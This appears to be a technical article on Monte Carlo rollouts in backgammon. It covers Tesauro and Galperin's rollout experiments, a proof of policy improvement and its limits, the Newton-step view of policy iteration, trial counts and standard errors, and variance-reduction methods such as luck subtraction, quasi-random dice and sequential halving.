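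Dice also make the values easier to learn. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a tiny change can turn one into another. In backgammon, a small change usually shifts the chances only a little. If a player leaves a checker one point in front of an opposing one, 11 of the 36 possible rolls contain the 1 that hits it, so the mistake lowers the player's chances of winning without making a loss certain. Because similar positions usually have similar values, the network can make a fair estimate for a new position from those it has seen.

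Pollack and Blair argue that randomness alone isn't enough. Monopoly has dice too, but an early lead in property tends to grow until the other players have no chance. To see how backgammon differs, they took positions from their best-known network's games against itself and played each one out 200 times. While the two sides' checkers could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. An early blunder therefore seldom decides the game, so later moves can still affect the result the network learns from.

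## How much does a rollout improve a player with a learned evaluation?

Backgammon players settled arguments with hand-played rollouts. Kleinman (1980), in *Propositions*, describes how two players who disagreed about a move would bet on it. They played the position out repeatedly, swapping sides between games, and whoever had the disputed roll made the move they believed in. If they disagreed about accepting a double, the player who would have declined it paid the other one point at the start of each game, and they played on with the cube at 2. To reduce luck, Kleinman recommended sets of 36 games, one for each possible first roll of the two dice.

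According to an article in GammOnLine (2000), a backgammon magazine, playing 100 games by hand takes several hours and still proves little. In *Reliability of robot rollouts, part I*, Bower (1997) quotes a 1980 magazine report of a computer that could run 1,000 trials in half an hour. The program played badly, but the report described this as a minor flaw because it played "equally poorly" for both sides. Bower thought this argument was mathematically poor. By 1995, Tesauro reported that computer rollouts were becoming the experts' standard way to check a move, although each decision took several hours of computing time.

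All these rollouts took place after the game, as analysis. With enough processors, a program could also run them during the game and use them to choose its moves.

### From analysis to play

*Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (Galperin, 1994), a two-page note from MIT, brought both the idea of rollouts and backgammon players' word for them into machine learning. The program first learned a simple evaluation function by playing against itself. To choose a move during play, it played many games to the end from the position after each legal move, then picked the move with the highest percentage of wins. These games are independent of each other, so hundreds of processors can share them with almost no communication.

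The rollout player won 75% of its games against the learned function playing without rollouts. Without gammons, that is an average gain of half a point per game. Galperin doesn't give the number of games, but the margin was larger than a much more complicated evaluation function had achieved with far more training.

Galperin thought it would be "formidable" to prove that rollouts must improve play. The worry was that the evaluation function might be "coherently flawed" and always miss the same strategy. Both sides would then miss it in every trial, and more trials wouldn't help.

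Tesauro and Galperin developed the method further in 1996. For each roll of the dice, their program worked as follows:

1. It listed the legal plays.
2. It started a full rollout of the position after each play.
3. As the results came in, it dropped plays that were unlikely to be the best, or too close to the best for the choice to matter.
4. It made the play with the highest average.

Even with this pruning, one move took about a million decisions by the base player. Human tournament players take around ten seconds per move, so matching their pace required 100,000 decisions per second. The experiments ran on IBM parallel supercomputers, typically with 16 to 32 processors.

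### Weak players with rollouts

The first base players were three simple networks without hidden units, which compute little more than a weighted sum of their inputs. They were trained on expert examples rather than through self-play. Lin-1 took only the number of checkers at each location as input and played like a poor intermediate. Lin-2 was the same network with random noise added to its evaluations, which lowered its play to about beginner level. Lin-3 had a few extra inputs about the danger of being hit.

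Tesauro and Galperin tested them in two ways. Each played thousands of games against TD-Gammon 2.1 set to its "1-ply" level, which doesn't look ahead, and each also chose moves in about 800 test positions. TD-Gammon had already rolled out every legal play in these positions, so the researchers could calculate how much equity each choice gave up.

| Base player | Points per game against TD-Gammon, alone | With rollouts | Average loss per test move, alone | With rollouts | Loss reduced by a factor of |
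|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Lin-1 | −0.52 | −0.01 | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
| Lin-2 | −0.65 | −0.02 | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 |
| Lin-3 | −0.32 | +0.04 | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 |

The gains against TD-Gammon, from 0.36 to 0.63 points per game, are far too large to be due to chance. The standard errors were about 0.005 for the base players, which played 30,000 games, and 0.02 for the rollout players, which played 5,000. Lin-3's final score of +0.04 is two standard errors above zero, so it was probably better than TD-Gammon without lookahead.

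On the test positions, TD-Gammon lost an average of 0.0120 points per move without lookahead and 0.00843 when it also searched the opponent's next roll ("2-ply"). Lin-1 with rollouts therefore played about as well as TD-Gammon without lookahead, and Lin-3 with rollouts played slightly better than the 2-ply version. With a few dozen weights and a great deal of computation during the game, these players matched a large network that had trained on more than a million games.

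TD-Gammon without lookahead also needed far less computation than Lin-3 with rollouts. TD-Gammon evaluated only about 20 positions per move, while Lin-3 needed ten seconds per move on 32 processors. Lin-3's 5,000 games took about 350 hours.

Rollouts cut the random player's loss per move by more than half, but it was still over three times that of Lin-1 without rollouts, so even a crude evaluation function led to better moves than averaging the results of random games.

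The two tests rank the rollout players in the same order, but the differences between players are not always the same size. On the test positions, Lin-2 with rollouts lost 0.0055 points more per move than TD-Gammon. Over the 25 or so moves a player makes in a game, that would add up to about 0.14 points, but in play Lin-2 with rollouts was only 0.02 points behind. The loss per move is therefore better for ranking players than for predicting their scores. The test positions may have been harder than average.

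### Stopping the trials early

Better base players should give better rollouts, but they are slower. The linear networks needed about 0.2 milliseconds per decision, so a million decisions took about seven seconds on 32 processors. TD-Gammon's network was at least 100 times slower, so each move would have taken more than ten minutes.

Tesauro and Galperin therefore used truncated rollouts. Each trial stops after T moves, unless the game ends first, and records the network's equity estimate. A T of zero gives the network's own evaluation of the position, and a large enough T gives a full rollout. Zare points out that ordinary lookahead is also a kind of truncated rollout, with a very small T and every dice roll included instead of a random sample.

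Shorter trials, with less luck in each, made the rollouts at least ten times faster, but they also let the network's own errors affect the result. These errors largely cancel over thousands of trials when the network rates some positions too high and others too low, but if it overrates nearly all the positions that follow one play, the rollout is biased towards that play.

The truncated rollouts used two networks with hidden units. They also used two settings for how readily the program cut trials short, a "thorough" one that ran more trials and an "optimistic" one that stopped sooner.

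| Base player | Loss per move, alone | Trials | Loss per move with truncated rollouts | Reduced by a factor of | Seconds per move on 32 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 11 steps, thorough | 0.00318 | 4.8 | 25 |
| 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 11 steps, optimistic | 0.00433 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 80 hidden units (TD-Gammon 2.1) | 0.0120 | 7 steps, thorough | 0.00181 | 6.6 | 65 |
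| 80 hidden units (TD-Gammon 2.1) | 0.0120 | 7 steps, optimistic | 0.00269 | 4.5 | 18 |

All four did better than the full rollouts with linear players, and the 10-unit network with optimistic settings was also slightly faster than Lin-3. Choosing a few moves well and then estimating the result accurately was a better use of the time than playing whole games with poor moves.

Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best humans would lose between 0.005 and 0.006 points per move on these positions, and concluded that their program might be playing better than any person. They also warned that the 80-unit result is suspect, because the rollouts used to grade it came from the same network. If TD-Gammon evaluates a type of position incorrectly, its full rollouts may be wrong in the same way, and the test would then count a wrong move as correct.

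The smaller network is less exposed to this problem, although it had the same input features as TD-Gammon. Its loss of 0.00318 was still well below the estimate for humans. The comparison with humans also depends on TD-Gammon's grading. If a strong player correctly disagreed with TD-Gammon, the test would count the player's move as an error. A match against top players would have been better evidence, but the experiments didn't include one.

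### Why rollouts can't make the base player worse

There is a short proof that rollouts improve the base player, or at least do no harm, despite Galperin's doubts. It applies when the opponent plays exactly as the base player does in the trials, so that the opponent's replies have fixed probabilities, like dice rolls.

Count all results from the point of view of the player who uses rollouts. Let Qπ(s, a) be the exact average result if this player makes move a in position s and the base player makes every later move for both sides. If the base player would choose π(s), then

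Vπ(s) = Qπ(s, π(s))

The rollout player chooses the move with the highest Qπ(s, a). The base player's own move is one of the candidates, so

max Qπ(s, a) ≥ Qπ(s, π(s)) = Vπ(s)

Choosing one move by rollout and then returning to the base player is therefore never worse than using the base player throughout. But a real rollout player chooses every move by rollout, so the proof needs a second step.

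Let Wₖ be the average result for a player who uses rollouts for the first k turns and follows the base player after that. W₀ is just Vπ(s). Now compare Wₖ with Wₖ₊₁. The two players make the same choices for k turns, so they reach every position with the same probability. On the next turn, one makes the best move according to the rollout and the other makes the base player's move, and from then on both follow the base player. By the first step, the player who used the extra rollout does at least as well from every position. So

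W₀ ≤ W₁ ≤ W₂ ≤ …

If games always end, the chance that one lasts beyond k turns falls towards zero as k grows. Backgammon results are always between −3 and +3, so the few longer games barely affect the average. Wₖ therefore approaches the average result of using rollouts on every turn, which must be at least Vπ(s).

*On-Line Policy Iteration with Trajectory-Driven Policy Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for problems with a fixed number of steps and no chance events, working backwards from the last step.

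This guarantee holds even if the base player is coherently flawed in Galperin's sense, because its opponent has the same flaw. But Galperin hoped to estimate the outcome between two optimal players, and the proof doesn't cover that.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof assumes exact averages, which would take infinitely many trials. If every estimate is instead within 0.01 points of the exact value, the program may prefer a move that is up to 0.02 points worse than the base player's. In the worst case, 25 such choices in a game would lose half a point. The strict guarantee therefore no longer holds, although actual sampling errors lose much less because they change the choice only when two moves are close in value.

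Truncated rollouts lack the guarantee for another reason. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it depends on starting from the value of an actual policy. A program that chooses moves by an arbitrary evaluation function doesn't have the guarantee, even with a step of lookahead. The network's estimate at the end of a truncated trial generally isn't the exact value of any policy, so the proof doesn't cover truncated rollouts, which gave the best results in the experiments.

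The assumption about the opponent matters even more. In the small tree from the start, B draws and A loses to one of Black's three replies. If the base player chooses B for White but picks Black's replies at random, the rollout ranks A above B, so the rollout player switches to A. This is an improvement against the random Black in the trials, as the proof guarantees, but against a Black player who finds the winning reply, White loses a game that the base player would have drawn.

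The guarantee therefore does not limit how much worse a rollout player can do than its base player against a different opponent. Galperin's 75% came from games against the base player, which is close to the case in the proof. In the 1996 matches, the opponent was TD-Gammon and the trials simulated a linear network. The gains of up to 0.63 points per game in those matches are an experimental finding about backgammon that does not follow from the proof alone.

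A recent chess experiment shows the same difficulty. In *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024) built a player from two existing chess programs. For each legal move, one program predicts the opponent's reply and the other evaluates the resulting position. This is like a truncated rollout with a single simulated reply and no randomness. They found that the program predicting the replies should play at least as well as the real opponent, because a disastrous move can look excellent if the predicted reply is weak.

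They also tested a "fortified" version, which switches to the evaluating program's own choice if that program scores it higher than the combined player's choice. With the strong chess program Stockfish in both roles, the unfortified player beat a separate copy of Stockfish 8–2 at half a second per evaluation but drew 10–10 at five seconds. The fortified version scored 10.5–9.5 at five seconds, too small a difference to mean much over 20 games. The opponent had only as much computing power as the combined player spent on a single candidate move, so the 8–2 result partly reflects the extra computation.

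### One step of policy iteration

The proof doesn't show how large the improvement will be, and Tesauro and Galperin wrote that its size surprised them. They described their algorithm as a single step of policy iteration, a standard method for finding optimal policies. Policy iteration calculates the value of every position under the current policy, builds a new policy that always chooses the best move under those values, and repeats. A rollout player does this once, and only for positions that come up in the game.

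Bertsekas (2024) argues in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that the first step often brings most of the gain because it is also a step of Newton's method. Newton's method solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess, solving the easier equation for that straight line, and using the answer as the next guess. (Bertsekas credits Tesauro with coining the word "rollout", but Galperin's note is earlier, and the 1996 paper uses the word as ordinary backgammon language.)

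Bertsekas illustrates the connection with a control problem that has only one variable. In a simple version of it, a controller has to bring a number x to zero. At each step it chooses a correction u and pays x² + u², and x changes to x + u. Suppose the base policy is to remove a fifth of x each time, so u = −0.2x. Each step then costs 1.04x², and x² shrinks to 0.64 of its previous size. The total cost is

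1.04x² / (1 − 0.64) = 2.889x²

The best possible policy costs 1.618x². A rollout chooses the u that minimises the cost of this step plus the cost of following the base policy afterwards:

x² + u² + 2.889(x + u)²

The resulting rule is u = −0.743x, and using it at every step costs 1.662x². One step of policy iteration has cut the excess cost by about 97%, from 1.271x² to 0.044x². A second step would leave only about 0.0001x².

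To see where the tangent comes in, write the total cost as Kx². For a fixed rule u = Lx, the cost satisfies

K = 1 + L² + (1 + L)²K

Each value of L makes the right-hand side a different straight line in K. The best possible cost satisfies K = F(K), where F(K) is the height of the lowest of these lines at K. Choosing the best correction for the current K picks the line that is tangent to the curve F at that point. Calculating the cost of the new rule means solving the equation with that line in place of F, so the two steps together make up a Newton step.

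*From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (2021) traces this connection to Kalaba's 1959 work, with a general treatment by Puterman and Brumelle in 1979. Near the solution, each Newton step leaves an error roughly proportional to the square of the previous error. A rollout should therefore improve a good base player by a larger factor than a bad one.

The connection is weaker when an opponent also chooses moves, because one player picks the highest value and the other picks the lowest, so the curve no longer bends consistently in one direction. Gundawar and colleagues avoid this by replacing the opponent with a program whose replies are fixed. The base player replaces the opponent in the same way in a backgammon rollout.

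### How well Newton's method fits the results

Tesauro and Galperin saw a rough trend towards larger improvement factors for stronger base players, and suggested that policy iteration's rapid convergence might explain it. The factor rose from 2.5 for the random player to 6.6 for TD-Gammon, although Lin-2 improved by a larger factor than the stronger Lin-1.

But the factor rises much more slowly than a squared error would imply. Lin-1's loss was about one-eighth of the random player's, so its factor should have been about eight times as large, or roughly 20, but it was 3.2. Sampling error and pruning would account for part of the shortfall, because a Newton step assumes exact values. The loss per move is also only an indirect measure of how far a policy's value is from the optimum. The backgammon data are compatible with Bertsekas's explanation but give it little support.

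Bertsekas goes further and says that the step taken during play is the main influence on the quality of the final policy, and that training is secondary. In these experiments, the starting point mattered at least as much. Adding full rollouts cut the loss by a factor of 2.5 to 3.9, while replacing the random base player with Lin-3, with rollouts in both cases, cut it by a factor of more than 17. A random player may be too far from optimal play for a Newton step to work well. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) raises this objection to Bertsekas's argument as a whole, since there seems to be no general rule for finding a good starting point.

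One step of policy iteration may also not be enough. Li and colleagues show that in a problem with N decisions, policy iteration is certain to reach the optimal policy after N steps. The first step makes the last decision perfect, because the base player has no decisions left to make after it. The second step makes the last two decisions perfect, and so on.

A second round of improvement during a game would require rollouts in which the rollout player itself chooses every move. If each choice takes a million decisions by the base player, and the outer rollout needs a million choices, a single move would take 10¹² decisions. Tesauro and Galperin suggested building the improvement into the network instead. One proposal was to train the network's estimate for each position towards the rollout value of the best move. Ordinary temporal-difference training uses the value of the move the base player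 chose, which may be a mistake. They thought the new target could bring the network closer to optimal play, and the improved network could then serve as the base player for further rollouts.

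## How many trials does a rollout need, and how can fewer suffice?

A rollout often has to detect a difference of a hundredth of a point between two plays, even though each game ends in a win or loss of at least one point. The number of trials needed depends on how much the results vary from game to game.

### The standard error of a difference

Let σ be the standard deviation of a single trial's result. The trials are independent, so their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, and the sum of N results has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The standard error of a rollout is therefore

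SE = σ / √N

Comparing plays A and B takes two rollouts, and each has its own error. If they use separate dice, the variances add again:

SE(A − B) = √(σ²/N + σ²/N) = σ√(2/N)

Backgammon players call this the joint standard deviation. It is about 1.4 times the standard error of either rollout.

Suppose σ is 1.3 points and the two plays differ by 0.01. For the gap to equal two standard errors,

0.01 = 2 × 1.3 × √(2/N), so N = 8 × 1.3² / 0.01² = 135,200

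Each play needs about 135,000 trials, and the rollouts will then rank the two plays correctly about 98% of the time. A gap of 0.1 needs only a hundredth as many trials, or about 1,350.

A spread of 1.3 points is realistic, if slightly low. In *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, a set of tables made with GNU Backgammon, 27.6% of the program's games against itself end in at least a gammon, including 1.2% that end in a backgammon. The squared result therefore averages 0.724 × 1 + 0.264 × 4 + 0.012 × 9 = 1.89, which gives a σ of 1.37. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026), a paper on the backgammon program of that name, reports 95% margins of about 0.00085 points over ten million games, which implies the same σ. This σ raises the requirement to about 150,000 trials per play.

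The doubling cube makes results vary much more. Gary Wong estimated a variance of about 9 per game, or a σ of 3, partly from several hundred games of his own. Strehl's matches with the cube imply a σ of about 2.8, even though he capped each result at 128 points. (In roughly two games per million, both programs kept redoubling in a position that both misjudged.) With a σ of 3, separating the two plays would take 720,000 trials of each.

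Bower (2001), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, gives an example of a rollout that was too short. In a race with known winning chances, one play wins 35.22% of the time and another 34.48%. After 360 trials each, the worse play was ahead by 36.4% to 35.6%. The joint standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points, so the 0.8-point lead meant very little. By the formula above, separating these plays by two standard errors would take about 33,000 trials each. Bower also ran a rollout of 552,380 trials, which ranked them correctly.

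### A million decisions in 1996 and now

Tesauro and Galperin's estimate of 10,000 or more trials per play is far below 135,000. With 10,000 trials, the joint standard deviation is 0.018 points, nearly twice the gap, and the better play has the higher average only about 71% of the time. That may be good enough for choosing a move during a game, since the wrong choice loses just 0.01 points and the average loss is about 0.003. It is much less satisfactory for determining which play is right.

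Even at 10,000 trials per play, a position with 20 legal plays requires 200,000 trials. Tesauro and Galperin expected pruning to reduce this to several tens of thousands. Each trial takes 25 to 30 decisions by the base player, which gives their figure of about a million decisions. Without pruning, 135,000 trials per play would require 67.5 million decisions at 25 per trial.

One processor of their supercomputer made about 5,000 decisions per second with the simplest linear network. Strehl timed current programs on one thread of each of two AMD desktop processors. The table gives the range across the two machines and the time a million decisions would take.

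| Base player | Decisions per second | Time for a million | Points per game against PureTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon, no lookahead ("0-ply") | 34,200–41,600 | 24–29 seconds | −0.085 |
| PureTD, no lookahead | 5,050–5,640 | about 3 minutes | – |
| GNU Backgammon, one turn ahead ("1-ply") | 1,090–1,440 | 12–15 minutes | −0.027 |
| GNU Backgammon, two turns ahead ("2-ply") | 57–75 | 4–5 hours | +0.021 |

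Three threads running GNU Backgammon without lookahead would therefore match the pace that once required a supercomputer, with a much better base player than a linear network. The full 67.5 million decisions would take one thread about half an hour. But looking two turns ahead makes each decision more than 500 times slower, which leaves time for far fewer trials.

Graphics processors (GPUs) can run many games at once. On a workstation with a consumer GPU, Strehl's program played 3,800 to 4,000 complete games per second against itself while also training its network. At that rate, 135,000 trials would take about 35 seconds. *Pgx* (Koyamada, Okano and colleagues, 2023) presents GPU simulators for backgammon, chess, Go and other games that run 10 to 100 times faster than existing ones in Python.

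Simulators for some games are faster still. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 42.8 million turns per second for an online strategy game on one Nvidia H200 GPU, compared with 684,000 for the same simulator on a 64-thread processor. Both tests used random moves, so these speeds apply only to random rollouts. Choosing moves with a neural network would add computing time to every turn.

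### Subtracting the luck

Most of the variation between trials comes from the dice, and a program can estimate how much each roll helped or hurt. Dahl's Jellyfish 2.0 introduced rollouts that use such estimates to reduce variance in early 1996. Dahl kept the exact method secret at first, and many players distrusted it. Montgomery's *Variance Reduction* (2000) explained the technique to them using a bear-off that lasts at most two more rolls.

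Blue rolls first and wins immediately with a double, because a double lets a player move four times instead of twice. After any other roll, White has one checker left and bears it off three times out of four. Blue's chance of winning is therefore

1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 37.5%

The luck of a roll is the value of the position after it minus the average value over all 36 possible rolls. If Blue rolls a double, Blue's chances rise from 37.5% to 100%, which is luck of +62.5 percentage points. Any other roll lowers them to 25%, for luck of −12.5. If White then fails to bear off, Blue's luck on White's roll is +75, and if White succeeds, it is −25.

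The program plays each trial to the end, then subtracts Blue's total luck from the result. If Blue misses the double and White fails to bear off, the adjusted result is 100 − (−12.5 + 75) = 37.5. The other two possible games also give 37.5, so one trial is enough when the luck values are exact.

A program that knew the exact values wouldn't need a rollout, so Montgomery also tried two worse sets of luck values. The crude set gives Blue +50 for a double and −10 for any other roll, then +45 if White fails and −15 if White succeeds. The reversed set takes the exact values and changes their signs, so it treats every good roll as a bad one. These are the results of Montgomery's ten sample games, in percent:

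| What happened | Games | Result | Crude luck | Result minus crude luck | Result minus exact luck | Result minus reversed luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rolled a double | 2 | 100 | +50 | 50 | 37.5 | 162.5 |
| No double, White failed | 3 | 100 | −10 + 45 = +35 | 65 | 37.5 | 162.5 |
| No double, White bore off | 5 | 0 | −10 − 15 = −25 | 25 | 37.5 | −37.5 |
| Average of the ten games | | 50 | | 42 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

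Blue was lucky to win five of the ten games. The crude estimates remove about two-thirds of the resulting error, while the reversed ones double it.

### Why bad luck estimates can't bias the answer

Some players reasonably distrusted variance reduction because it uses the program's evaluations to adjust the results, and they were running rollouts because they didn't trust those evaluations.

The proof that this is harmless takes only a few lines. Let v(d) be the program's evaluation after roll d and the play that follows, and let p(d) be the probability of that roll. The estimated luck is

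L(d) = v(d) − Σ p(d′) v(d′)

where the sum runs over all possible rolls d′. The average luck over all rolls is

Σ p(d) L(d) = Σ p(d) v(d) − Σ p(d′) v(d′) = 0

because the probabilities add up to 1 and the two sums are the same. This is true on every turn, whatever happened before, so the total luck in a game also averages zero. Subtracting it leaves the average result unchanged. The proof puts no conditions on v, so the evaluations can be as bad as you like.

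The reversed values also average zero, because 1/6 × (−62.5) + 5/6 × 12.5 = 0. When Montgomery continued the example to 30 games, the average with reversed luck fell from 62.5% to 35.8%, close to the true 37.5%.

The proof requires the program to compare each roll with the average over all rolls, not with its own evaluation of the position before the roll. In Zare's (2000) example, a program evaluates a position at +0.2, but half the rolls lead to +1 and the other half to −1. The average after rolling is 0, so the luck is +1 or −1. If luck were measured from +0.2 instead, it would be +0.8 or −1.2, which averages −0.2, and subtracting it would make the adjusted results 0.2 points too high.

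If a program did this on every turn, the changes in its evaluation would add up to the final result minus the starting evaluation. Subtracting them from the result would leave the starting evaluation. Every trial would therefore give the same answer, with no sampling error, and the rollout would add nothing to that evaluation.

With the correct method, something more useful remains. Write vₖ for the evaluation after k turns, and aₖ for the average evaluation over the next roll from that position. The adjusted result is then

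a₀ + (a₁ − v₁) + (a₂ − v₂) + …

up to the last turn of the game. Each trial starts with the value from looking one roll ahead, then adds the corrections that a further roll of lookahead makes along the way. The manual for GNU Backgammon also describes variance reduction in these two ways, as cancelling luck or as using later evaluations to correct earlier ones, and says that they are equivalent. If the evaluation function passed Dahl's test for perfection, every correction would be zero.

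### How many trials this saves

The gain is the ratio of the variances before and after the adjustment. In Montgomery's example, an ordinary result is 100 or 0, with a variance of 37.5 × 62.5 = 2,344. With the crude luck values, it is

1/6 × (50 − 37.5)² + 5/24 × (65 − 37.5)² + 5/8 × (25 − 37.5)² = 281

One adjusted game is worth about eight ordinary ones. But with the reversed values, the two possible results are 200 apart instead of 100. This quadruples the variance, so it takes four adjusted games to equal one ordinary game.

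Montgomery puts the usual reduction in backgammon at a factor of about 25, which would cut the 135,000 trials per play to 5,400. Zare gives a factor of 10 or more when the program evaluates the position well, which would leave 13,500 trials or fewer, and perhaps only 3 when it doesn't, which would leave 45,000.

Published rollouts suggest that large gains are common. Zare's rollout of 1,440 trials had a 95% margin of 0.013, which implies a σ of about 0.25 points per adjusted trial. The reported wins and gammons imply a σ of 1.37 without the adjustment, so the adjustment reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of about 30. In *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, the standard error after 46,656 trials was less than 0.001, compared with about 0.006 for the same number of ordinary trials. That reduces the trials needed by a factor of at least 40, although the choice of dice also contributed.

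Variance reduction can also increase the standard error. In a published exchange with Jacobs, Montgomery describes a 72-game rollout where this happened because Jellyfish had "no clue" about that kind of position. The program still reported the correct, larger standard error, so a user could see that variance reduction had failed.

The method also takes extra computation. A base player without lookahead evaluates about 20 plays for the roll that came up. To find the average, it has to do the same for all 21 distinct rolls, which cancels most of a 25-fold gain. But a base player that looks one roll ahead has already calculated the averages, so the adjustment adds very little computation. That is why Montgomery credits variance reduction with making rollouts practical at the programs' slower, stronger levels.

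The idea works outside games too. *Variance reduction for Markov chain processes using state space evaluation* (Dahl, 2001) presents it as a general method for simulations. In a simple model of combat, the method reduced the variance by a factor of more than 80, after allowing for the extra computation.

Truncating the trials can save time too, sometimes by a factor of 50 according to Zare, but at the cost of more systematic error.

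### Dice that cover every roll

Another way to reduce the effect of luck is to choose the dice more evenly, as Kleinman recommended for rollouts by hand. GNU Backgammon does this with "quasi-random dice" (Thyssen, 2003, *What's quasi-random dice?*). Of every 36 trials, exactly one starts with 1-1, two start with 2-1, and so on. With 1,296 trials (36²), every combination of the first two rolls appears in the right proportion, and with 46,656 (36³), so does every combination of the first three.

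In Montgomery's bear-off, fixing the proportions of the first roll would remove one-third of the variance. Fixing the proportions of both rolls together would remove all of it, because Blue would always win exactly 486 of 1,296 trials, or 37.5%. In a full game, with dozens of rolls still to come, the first few rolls account for much less of the variance.

The order of the trials matters if someone stops the rollout early. A program that worked through the 1,296 combinations in a simple order might give the first 36 trials every possible first roll, but always 1-1 as the second. GNU Backgammon shuffles the sequence so that each set of 36 trials contains the right mix of first and second rolls. Zare warned in 2002 that the programs of the time didn't always do this carefully enough, so stopping partway could skew the results. He also noted that their reported standard errors tended to be too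 large when they used this method.

### Giving rival plays the same luck

The calculation of 135,000 trials assumes that the rollouts of plays A and B have nothing to do with each other. If good luck for one tends to go with good luck for the other, some of it cancels in the difference. For two plays with the same σ and a correlation of ρ between their results,

SE(A − B) = σ√(2(1 − ρ)/N)

A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of trials needed.

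Similarly, in Zare's five short rollouts of a doubling decision, the estimated value of doubling ranged from 0.625 to 0.955, and the value of waiting ranged from 0.637 to 0.829. But each rollout produced both numbers from the same 36 games, so they rose and fell together. The advantage of doubling over waiting varied less, from −0.012 to +0.126.

When two different plays are rolled out with the same dice, the games soon diverge, and a roll that wins after one play may be useless after the other. Bob Koca suggested matching the quality of the rolls instead. If play A gets its fifth-best roll of the 36, play B should get its fifth-best roll too. Koca compared this to measuring the height difference between husbands and wives by using married couples instead of two unrelated samples.

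Maini (2009), in *A new variance reduction technique*, replied that if Dahl's luck adjustment were perfect, there would be no luck left to match. Maini also suggested giving play B the roll whose luck was closest to A's, instead of the one with the same rank. That could bias the results, because it could pair several of A's rolls with the same one of B's and leave out some of B's other rolls. Matching by rank keeps B's dice fair because it pairs each of A's 36 rolls with a different one of B's.

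Veness, Lanctot and Bowling, in *Variance Reduction in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2011), tested three such methods in a search that builds a tree from its trials. They used shared random numbers, as above, and "antithetic" trials, which pair a lucky sequence of dice with an unlucky one. The third method, control variates, is the general form of luck subtraction. It replaces a result X with

Z = X + c(Y − E[Y])

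where Y is any quantity that varies with the result and has a known average, E[Y]. Subtracting luck in backgammon corresponds to c = −1, with an average luck of zero. The best choice is c = −Cov(X, Y)/Var(Y), which reduces the variance by the square of the correlation between X and Y. For Montgomery's reversed luck values, the best c is +1, which turns them back into perfect ones. A program has to estimate c from its trials, however, and this can introduce a small bias that disappears as the number of trials grows.

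The researchers used single-player versions of the dice games Pig and Can't Stop and the card game Dominion. In Pig, a player keeps rolling dice to build up points but loses them by rolling a 1. The control variate compared the actual frequency of 1s with the expected frequency. In this game, the best combination of methods did better than ordinary search did with twice as many trials. The improvement was equivalent to running 50–60% more trials in Can't Stop and 25–40% more in Dominion. Control variates helped in all three games, but the researchers found no useful antithetic pairing for Dominion.

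These gains are much smaller than in backgammon, probably because each control variate tracked just one kind of event, while a backgammon program evaluates every roll. The experiments also showed why sampling error matters even when systematic error is larger. Pig is small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could measure both errors. Systematic error dominated the estimated value of rolling again. But the choice of move depends on the difference in value between rolling and stopping. Systematic error largely cancelled out in that difference, and sampling error dominated up to about 1,000 trials.

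### Dropping weak plays and knowing when to stop

Not every play needs the same number of trials. In Bower's race, a third play won only 30.42% of the time and came last in all ten of the 36-trial rollouts, so running it for tens of thousands of trials would have been unnecessary.

Suppose variance reduction has lowered σ from 1.3 to 0.26 points, and the program drops a play once it is three joint standard deviations behind the leader. A play that is 0.1 points worse than the leader will typically last about 120 trials, one that is 0.05 worse about 490, and one that is 0.01 worse about 12,000. So most of the 20 or so legal plays drop out early, and the program spends most of its time on the few that are close.

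One play's lead over another has to be measured against the joint standard deviation of the two results. Jacobs rolled out two ways of playing an opening 2-1, with 864 trials each. One was ahead by 0.021 points. The standard errors were 0.010 and 0.011, so Jacobs took this for a lead of two standard deviations. Montgomery pointed out that the joint standard deviation was 0.015, which made the lead only 1.4 standard deviations. Jacobs had also run a rollout of 12,960 trials, in which the other play was slightly ahead.

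According to Bower's figures, a lead of one joint standard deviation gives 84% confidence that the play is actually better, two gives 97.7%, and three gives 99.87%. These percentages apply to a single comparison at the end of a rollout. A program that checks after every trial, with many plays still in contention, is much more likely to find a false lead by chance. It therefore needs a threshold higher than two joint standard deviations and a minimum number of trials before it drops any play.

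Some plays are too close for any practical rollout to separate. In *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, the two best plays for a 3-2 scored +0.0053 and +0.0052. The standard error was 0.001 after 46,656 trials, so separating the two plays by two joint standard deviations would take about 37 million trials each. The full set of rollouts had already taken more than seven months. Zare recommends accepting "the plays are close" as an answer, because the systematic error may well be larger than the gap.

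In *Feature request*, Yep (2009) asked GNU Backgammon's developers to have the program use standard errors to choose which play gets the next trials. The same rule could apply to a whole match. The program would give every candidate play at least 36 trials, then continue until all the standard errors were below 0.02.

Computer scientists call the general problem "best-arm identification", after the arms of slot machines with unknown payouts. The player wants to find the best machine in a limited number of pulls, and doesn't care about the money won or lost while testing. Sequential halving, a simple solution, divides the pulls equally between rounds, and each round's share equally between the remaining machines. After each round, it drops the worse half.

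With 16 plays and a total of 64,000 trials, there are four rounds of 16,000. Each play gets 1,000 trials in the first round, then the best eight get 2,000 more each, the best four another 4,000 each, and the last two another 8,000 each. If the program keeps the earlier results, the two finalists have 15,000 trials each, compared with 4,000 if it had divided the trials equally. This roughly halves their joint standard deviation for the same total work. The method needs no confidence limit, but it always selects a winner, even when the last two plays are practically equal.

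## How accurate is a rollout once chance has been averaged out?

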